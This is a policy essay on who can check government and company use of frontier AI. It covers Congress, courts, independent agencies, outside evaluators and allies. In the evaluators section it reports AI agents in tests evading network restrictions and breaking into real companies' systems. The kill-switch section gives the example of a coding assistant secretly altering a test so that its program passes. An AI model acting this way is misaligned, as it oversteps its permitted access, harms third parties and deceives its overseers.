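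Secrecy gave the committee much of its power, because other members of Congress knew little about nuclear weapons and mostly had to take its word. The commission couldn't play the House off against the Senate, because one committee dealt with it for both chambers. Committee members also stayed for many years and often knew the subject better than the commissioners, who changed more often.

But the committee never had a veto over the use of a nuclear weapon, and it rarely tried to limit the programs it oversaw. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee later pushed for nuclear submarines and power stations. By the 1970s critics complained that the same people were promoting nuclear power and checking that it was safe. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for much the same reason. Several of the committee's leading members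 retired, and other committees wanted part of its jurisdiction. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over legislation, and Congress abolished the committee later that year.

The same could happen to a permanent AI committee, especially if its members came to see their job as promoting AI to compete with China. This is a good reason to keep the final vote with the whole Congress, as O'Keefe does, even if a specialised committee reads the proposals first.

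### Gridlock and state capacity

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular, polarised and often unable to act, and that his procedure could cripple the state's ability to do its job. He replies that Congress has managed this kind of detail before. Early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their daily rations, and today's Congress still decides on major weapons purchases one by one. He adds that automating the executive without more aggressive oversight would be a disaster. This explains why the executive needs oversight, but it doesn't show that Congress is able to provide it.

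Congress's record on AI is poor. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI, many of them with technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, list bills on election fakes, high-risk systems and personal data that failed despite support from both parties. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* similarly concluded in September 2026 that earlier working groups had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

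Those bills failed partly because nobody in power needed them. Under O'Keefe's ban, the president would need Congress to act, and would have to lobby for the system, offer concessions and supply evidence. Congress tends to pass what a president badly wants. Breyer suggested that the chambers could also promise a vote on each request by a deadline, without amendments or a filibuster. That would remove most of the delay, but 41 senators could no longer block a system, and a president whose party held both chambers could get approval within weeks.

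Congress might also give its consent too easily. It passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, with one senator voting against. Sixteen of the act's provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent. Expiry dates like those O'Keefe recommends help only if a later Congress is willing to let the powers expire.

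Another problem is that developers replace their best models every few months, and passing a bill can easily take longer. O'Keefe would let Congress allow some changes in advance, such as security fixes and a better interface, while forbidding new and riskier uses. But the department's most common request would probably be to swap the underlying model for a newer one. If Congress allows that freely, it no longer knows what it has approved, but if it requires a new law each time, investigators will have to work with an outdated system. Congress could instead let CAIRO repeat the original tests on each new model and send it back to Congress only if the results differed.

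### Germany's parliament and its army

In a parliamentary system, the prime minister or chancellor normally leads the majority in the chamber that would have to consent. Germany shows what a consent rule can do under these conditions. Its parliament, the Bundestag, must approve each armed mission abroad. The Constitutional Court imposed this rule in 1994, and a 2005 statute sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission's purpose, area, maximum number of soldiers, length and cost. Members can't amend the request, but they can reject it, and they can withdraw their consent later.

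The German Bundestag has never refused a government request to send troops abroad. In November 2001, some members of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition opposed sending troops to support the American campaign against terrorism. Schröder tied the request to a vote of confidence, so rejecting the mission would have brought down the government. He won by 336 votes to 326. American senators would not face the same pressure, because they can vote against a president's AI system without removing the president.

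The German rule still constrains a government somewhat, because the government has to work out beforehand what its coalition partners will accept and then defend a written mandate in public. Applied to the search for suspects, the rule would probably produce a narrower system and a public record of its limits, but it wouldn't stop a determined government with a disciplined majority. Requiring the consent of two-thirds of the members would give the opposition a veto in most parliaments.

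Germany also has an emergency exception, which O'Keefe's proposal lacks. When a delay would be dangerous, the government can send troops immediately but must ask for the Bundestag's consent straight afterwards. If the Bundestag refuses, the mission ends. A similar exception would suit an AI system that the government needed to trace an attack already under way, but it would be risky for one that could do lasting harm in a week.

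### Congress after the November 2026 elections

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Forethought had expected divided government to give Congress a stronger motive to oversee the executive, and Democrats are already promising investigations. Twenty-seven House Democrats have asked 12 technology contractors, including Palantir, about their work for the Department of Homeland Security (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Those contractors may not answer freely, because Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates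 Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*.

The president is the main obstacle to O'Keefe's founding statute, because he can veto the ban before it gives Congress any advantage. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trump told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won. To override him, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants strict AI regulation, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but he doubts that a strong one could survive a veto unless another shocking incident changed members' minds.

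In 1973 Congress imposed a similar requirement when it passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto. The president must withdraw troops from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay, so congressional inaction counts against the president, as it would under O'Keefe's proposal. Presidents have got round this limit by interpreting the law narrowly. When American aircraft were still bombing Libya after 60 days in 2011, Barack Obama's administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". A future Justice Department could similarly argue that its system only "assists" investigators, so the definition of a Protected Use Case would matter as much as the ban.

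Congress could also put the ban into a bill that the president can't easily veto. Forethought recommends the annual defence and intelligence bills, where a new provision is easier to pass than it would be as a separate bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode the veto by large majorities in both chambers.

The 2027 defence bill shows what members will accept so far. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, with a way to intervene or switch them off, and would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Republican majority accepted text that closely follows a Democratic bill but is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. These are standing rules,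 and none would require Congress to approve a particular system. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, but the approval would come from senior Pentagon officials, who answer to the president.

Even this bill may not pass on time. The House approved its version in July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate failed to open debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Committee leaders were still negotiating a joint text in late November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. A defence bill is also an awkward place for a rule about the Justice Department. The Total Information Awareness precedent suggests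 that a limit on the system for finding suspects would fit better in the department's own spending bill, though Congress would have to renew the limit every year because it would cover only one year's spending.

Congress can create a new committee without the president's signature, but some of its members are opposed. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) asked the candidates for Senate Democratic leader to consider a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the post, preferred a joint committee that would leave lawmaking to existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that taking the issue away from committees like his "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some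 incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House are also lobbying against a select committee, to protect their own jurisdictions. Schumer beat Van Hollen on 1 December and has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

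## The case for review by courts

Federal courts already have some power over what the government does with AI, while Congress would need a new law to gain a veto over individual AI systems. Judges serve for life, and the president can't dismiss them. A judge also has to rule when someone brings a proper case, but a congressional committee can ignore a problem for years.

Courts can intervene at three points. Before the government acts, a judge can refuse a warrant. For example, officials using O'Keefe's system for finding suspects would still need a warrant to read a suspect's email. After an official gives an order, a judge can block it with an injunction. And when the government orders a company to shut down a model, a judge can review that decision before or after the shutdown.

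Except when they issue warrants, courts usually act late. A judge can't hear a case until someone with standing sues, meaning someone the government has harmed or is about to harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on foreign surveillance. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. People an AI system had flagged in secret would face the same difficulty.

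Plaintiffs also need evidence and time. The Lawfare article points out that a government AI system could hack a rival politician without revealing whom it worked for, so the victim might not know whom to sue. When a system acts too fast for an injunction, plaintiffs can only seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to win against the federal government. O'Keefe therefore considers advance approval at least as important as later review.

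### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, is the fullest test so far of what courts will do. The department's contract let it use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only by legal means, because it couldn't see what the department did with Claude and couldn't switch it off.

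In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders said in December that he would have to call them in real time for an exception. If they did say that, a military commander would understandably object.

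On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

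In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It restored the position of 27 February, before Trump's announcement, but left the department free to switch to another supplier by lawful means. In her final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a public matter, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without that speech, and it failed.

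Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force. The four-page memo behind the designation included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a national security threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority for the wider boycott and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She could reach these conclusions by comparing what officials said they feared with how they behaved, without needing to understand how a language model works.

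The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, concerned a law that Notice & Comment, a legal blog, describes as rarely used. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing one company's financial loss against "judicial management" of how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, but the majority in Washington read the law before it more broadly, as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive. Since Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would add more, according to ETV Bharat's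 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the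 request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. But on 2 December the court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

By early December the full court had not announced a decision in Anthropic's case, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who builds on Claude.

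### What the judges left open

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Lin said the department could choose any supplier, so it can avoid limits on either use by buying a model from a company that accepts "all lawful uses". Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for criticising the government, which is much less than a veto over what the government does with AI.

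Court review could still help keep control divided. After the designation, over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A supplier that faces ruin for refusing a demand will usually comply. If courts reliably prevented that kind of punishment, companies would be freer to refuse, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this protection doubtful for military suppliers.

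The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that national security shouldn't end judicial review. But *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a fair objection to a supplier's veto, but a weaker defence of the boycott, which also covered work unrelated to the military.

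Anthropic was also an unusually strong plaintiff. It had money, good lawyers and months of emails, and the president had announced its punishment on social media. A citizen singled out for investigation by a secret system would have none of these advantages.

### Persuading a judge first

The Cato Institute proposed in November 2026 that the government should have to persuade a judge before it shuts down any model. A statute would name one agency to bring such cases, and the agency would have to prove that the model posed a catastrophic risk. In an emergency the judge would rule faster, but the government would still need approval. Cato reasons that officials usually need a judge's permission for searches and for restraints on speech, even when national security is at stake. It also argues that an executive who could act without a judge's approval could shut down models whose output it dislikes.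 The institute had already sided with Anthropic in court by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

Cato proposes a threshold that leaves little room for argument. It gives the example of a draft bill by Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Cato leaves the exact figures open.

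This rule would have changed the Fable 5 episode of June 2026, in which a private letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline. The department would have had to show a judge how a method of bypassing the safeguards could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If Anthropic was right that the method exposed only minor, known flaws, the judge would probably have refused. If the government had better evidence, it could have shown it to the judge in private. Under existing law, Anthropic would have found it harder to challenge the department in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review.

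However, a numerical threshold such as 50 casualties is easy to apply only after an attack. A judge ruling beforehand has to decide whether a model that has hurt nobody is likely to contribute to an attack on that scale, and the experts on the two sides will disagree.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before Congress takes nearly the opposite approach. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to keep the technical ability to shut their models down. If the secretary of homeland security found that a "covered incident" had occurred, he could order a developer to use that ability. He would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national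 intelligence, but neither could stop him. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The developer would have 48 hours to ask the same secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling, and it doesn't say that the government must prove its case. The court could suspend the order while it considered the case, but it declined to do that for Anthropic in April, and its expedited ruling took until late September, long enough that a model kept off in the meantime would be out of date when it returned.

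Parts of the bill's threshold are clear. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. But another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model outside testing pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, whether or not it does harm. That might include a coding assistant secretly altering a test so that its own program passes. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident like that. The secretary couldn't act on a forecast alone, though, because a covered incident must already have happened.

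According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". All these proposals concern the government's power over companies, and none would help a judge stop a system that the government runs itself, which is the danger O'Keefe has in mind.

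### Delay, deference and disobedience

The obvious objection to Cato's rule is that even a quick hearing may come too late to stop an attack. Congress could let an official shut a model down at once, but make the order lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. American wiretap law similarly lets investigators start listening without a judge's approval in some emergencies, but they must apply for it within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses.

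| | AI Kill Switch Act | Cato's proposal | Emergency order that lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Homeland security secretary | A judge | An official |
| Who has to go to court | The company | The government | The government |
| If the court does nothing | The model stays off | The model stays on | The model comes back after a few days |

The lapsing order seems the best of the three. A mistaken shutdown would disrupt the company and its users for a few days, but they could recover. Congress would also have to forbid a second order on the same facts, or an official could renew the shutdown every week.

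Deference is a harder problem, because judges hesitate to overrule the executive on national security. They can recognise a pretext, as Lin did, but when an official sincerely overestimates a danger, the official's emails won't contradict the stated reasons. A judge could appoint an independent expert to examine the model, though there are few qualified experts without ties to the AI companies.

The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. It became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and, by most accounts, revealed nothing secret about the equipment. Congress could require judges to read such evidence in private,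 as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already does with secret surveillance requests. Insiders could also reveal evidence. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let workers who suffered retaliation for reporting AI dangers go to federal court if the Labor Department hadn't ruled on their complaints within 180 days (Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*).

Finally, the executive may disobey court orders. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department. Presidents have still usually complied. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman had unlawfully seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, he returned them at once. Compliance is less certain now, and the site that published Morse's article keeps a tracker of government non-compliance in cases about unlawful detention. Automation would make disobedience easier,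 as it does with any legal check. The scholars in Lawfare ask whether engineers could build government AI to obey court orders automatically. Such a system would have to recognise a genuine order, and the officials running it could still disconnect it from the court.

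## The case for independent agencies and outside evaluators

Few judges know how a language model works, and Congress can take a year to pass a law about language models. An independent agency could employ people who test models full-time, and it could rule on each new model as it arrived. Such agencies usually have several members from both parties, who serve staggered fixed terms. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent but, in the traditional design, can dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty.

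Protection from dismissal matters most when the president badly wants a particular answer. Suppose a five-member AI commission has to approve the Justice Department's system for finding suspects. The commission's engineers discover that the system flags donors to the opposition twice as often as donors to the governing party, but the president wants it running before the election. If he can dismiss the members, each knows that voting no may get her fired and that a more obliging successor will vote yes anyway. If he can't, she can base her vote on what the engineers found.

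Central banks are the usual model for independent agencies. Hamilton wanted a single, energetic president, but in 1790 he also argued that the national bank should have private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Chief Justice Roberts quotes the passage in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Just as a government that needs money is tempted to print it, one that fears losing power might be tempted to switch on a surveillance system too early.

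Independence also makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible. Bhagwat and Brownstein (2025), two law professors who want to limit the president's power, concede in *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* that presidential control makes agencies more accountable than they were. They add that voters judge a president on his whole record, not on one agency's decision.

### The Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor

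For 90 years American law allowed this kind of protection. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, over policy disagreements. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled for the executor. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president did not need full control over it. *A President Unbound* quotes the Court's further concern that a power to dismiss commissioners would have a "coercive influence" on them.

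In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the same commission without accusing her of anything. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held, in line with the unitary executive theory, that anyone who uses executive power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. The majority counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive power. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution never mentions dismissal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

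On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court voted five to four to keep her in office for the time being, because Trump had not shown her the evidence or given her a chance to respond. It also held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause, mainly because the country has had independent national banks since its founding. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that the exception may not cover the Federal Reserve's work outside monetary policy.

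An AI agency has no such history to appeal to. If it licensed models or fined developers, it would be enforcing the law against private companies, and the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

A powerful AI agency could then worsen the concentration of power. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, observed that the ruling removed the agencies' independence but not their powers, so that "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too" (The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris*). If Congress had set up a strong AI licensing commission in 2024, Trump would now control which companies could release a model. Gorsuch also thought Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back.

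### What kind of AI agency could still be independent

The safest design is an agency that works for Congress. The majority in *Slaughter* said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Before the ruling, Bhagwat and Brownstein had proposed something similar: expert agencies, with members from both parties, that would draft laws on technical subjects. If a draft won a bipartisan supermajority inside the agency, both chambers would have to vote on it, without a filibuster in the Senate. The agencies couldn't make or apply rules.

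O'Keefe's congressional AI office would also fit this description. It would advise Congress, which would have a veto under his proposed ban, but the office itself would not have one.

An executive agency could also keep some independence through its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one minority-party vote. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, the president's party can hold at most three, and approval takes four votes. The president could dismiss the two opposition members, but the remaining three couldn't approve anything.

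A commission's power to restrain a president's use of AI depends on what happens when the commission can't act. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, and for most of that year the board had too few members to decide cases. If an AI system may run unless the commission objects, a president can remove the check by dismissing commissioners until too few remain to act. Requiring the commission's approval before the system runs would make such dismissals self-defeating, because the commission could no longer approve the system. The president could still nominate pliable replacements, though the Senate would have to confirm them. Requiring approval for every commercial release would be too blunt, because one vacancy could halt the whole industry, but the requirement might suit domestic surveillance.

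Congress may also be able to protect some lower-level inspectors from dismissal. A later analysis in Lawfare argues that *Slaughter* covers only the heads of agencies. According to Ballotpedia, the majority also accepted that some public offices carry no executive power. An official who only tested models and published the results might therefore be safe from dismissal, but one who could order a shutdown probably wouldn't be.

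### Where the current proposals put the veto

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to WLRN, this official could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, with requirements that depend on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary would have the power to suspend a company's work, and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The president can dismiss both officials. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would similarly have placed testing of advanced models in the Department of Energy.

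*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a more ambitious plan by Dartmouth College students Verma, Salha and colleagues, proposes a new federal department under a Secretary of AI. Companies could develop any system, but the riskiest would need a certificate from an expert review board before deployment. The board would also have the final say on AI inside the government, which the published outlines of the FRONTIER Act don't cover. The students compare their agency's independence to the Federal Reserve's, but the Court's reasons for protecting the Federal Reserve don't extend to a new regulator. They also want the House to confirm board members, although the Constitution gives that role to the Senate.

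| Proposal | Who appoints | Who could dismiss after *Slaughter* | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The president, with the Senate's consent, as is usual for such posts | The president | A company's development work, by order of the commerce secretary |
| Verma and colleagues' review board | The president, with the consent of both chambers | Probably the president | Deployment by companies and by the government |
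| Hastings-Woodhouse's board for a national project | The president, with the Senate's consent | Probably the president | Large training runs and new internal uses |
| Bhagwat and Brownstein's agencies | Congress | Congress | Nothing |

All the bodies in the table that can stop something would probably answer to the president. That may be acceptable for checking companies, since a president can have good reasons to restrain a careless developer, but it gives little protection against a president who misuses AI.

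### How the Atomic Energy Commission lost the bomb

The United States once gave a civilian agency physical possession of a weapon that its armed forces wanted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five civilian commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of making and keeping atomic bombs. They had much the same protection from dismissal as Humphrey. But the act also let the president order the commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces, so the commissioners could refuse a general's request only if the president had not ordered the delivery.

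At first, custody gave the commission physical control over whether a bomb could be used. The nuclear material in an early bomb came in a removable capsule, and the bomb couldn't produce a nuclear explosion without it. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), is the fullest account of how the commission lost that control. The Defense Department won the argument over custody, but its history also includes the commission's side.

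In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the armed forces to the commission, wrote that the military needed actual custody of the bombs to be prepared to use them at all times. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, answered that soldiers had no experience storing or maintaining them. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols argued for unity of command, writing that if two masters controlled one function, simple confusion might keep somebody from acting. That July, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the military custody of the stockpile. Truman refused and said publicly that custody was a matter for "the civil authorities".

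Lilienthal's argument that the military lacked the skill to look after the commission's bombs did not last, because the commission relied on soldiers to do it. By 1950 one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and repaired the weapons.

Because of the Korean War, Truman then let the armed forces keep bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, so that only the capsules would have to travel in a crisis. In April 1951 he approved the first transfer of capsules, which went to Guam in June. He had already decided when the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, reached the White House to discuss the transfer. At least one commissioner had come to think of the commission's custody as "an empty concept".

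President Eisenhower sent more capsules abroad in 1953. Under a compromise he tried in August 1955, bombs of more than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, could go to military bases and ships but would stay in the commission's custody, accompanied by civilian custodians. The armed forces complained that the custodians complicated transport and kept crews from loading complete weapons in time. A practice alert in June 1955 had already exposed serious delays in transferring weapons.

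From May 1956, all finished weapons would pass to the military automatically if certain commanders declared a defence emergency. The commission also began using military officers as its custodians, and from February 1957 it did so wherever the big bombs were stored outside its own sites. A base commander could therefore hold the bombs for the commission while commanding the crews waiting to load them.

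In February 1959 Eisenhower ended the compromise, leaving the military with about four-fifths of the nuclear stockpile. The stockpile had grown from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000. By the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission was due to keep only 1,800 weapons, or about 6%. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing those over too, because doing so would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

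Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended mainly because of the argument about speed. Truman had rejected the argument for unity of command in 1948. But by the 1960s missiles stood in silos and submarines with their warheads attached, and the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes, which left no role for a civilian holding a separate nuclear capsule.

An AI agency could avoid some of the commission's weaknesses. If it kept the weights of a military model, it could employ its own engineers instead of borrowing the army's. Congress could also require more than a presidential order before the agency released the weights. But if the army needed the model to respond to attacks within seconds, the agency would face the same pressure to hand it over in advance.

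### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators start from a weaker position than the commission did, because they rely on the companies they evaluate to give them access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators under such arrangements "can look and warn, but not stop".

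Inspection can still do a lot of good. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outsider whose only job was to read those records might have found the evidence sooner, but could also have misread it, as OpenAI's engineers did with the unauthorised traffic.

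An embedded evaluator who found such a case the day before a release could object, but the company could still release the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose three stages. Companies would first publish who inside them can stop a model and whether anyone has tested that power. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the authority to stop a model, and eventually a law would make the arrangement permanent. They compare the arrangement to a rocket launch, in which each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A company could sign such a contract now, but it could also decline to renew it once the supervisor became inconvenient.

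Licensed auditors could have firmer legal backing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but it would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The threat of losing that protection would give auditors leverage, even though they couldn't forbid a release. However, developers might shop around for the most lenient auditor, as banks did for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Government could assign the auditors instead, but under the FRONTIER Act the president could dismiss at will the official who licensed them.

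Congress also can't give a private auditor the final decision on whether a model is released. The Supreme Court has allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry only while a government agency keeps authority over them, and after *Slaughter* the president will usually control that agency. Congress could more safely require a developer to wait, say, 30 days after an auditor files a report before releasing a model, and require the auditor to send the report to Congress and the agency at the same time. The auditor couldn't stop the release, but the company couldn't keep the warning to itself, and a court or regulator would have a month to act on it.

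## The case for giving allied states a vote

A party that wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress can weaken every domestic check at the same time. Its senators confirm the judges, its president can dismiss most agency heads, and its committee chairs decide what to investigate. If a decision about frontier AI also needed Japan's consent, a president who had captured his own government would still have to persuade the Japanese government, whose prime minister neither he nor his party can dismiss.

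An ally such as Japan would have its own reason to object, because a president who no longer needs his voters or his generals is more dangerous to other countries too. But an ally cares most about its own safety. It might strongly oppose a new cyberweapon but accept the Justice Department's system for finding suspects, particularly if the president offered lower tariffs in return. A foreign vote therefore seems best suited to decisions that threaten foreigners as well as Americans, such as whom a very powerful model obeys.

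### Nine founders

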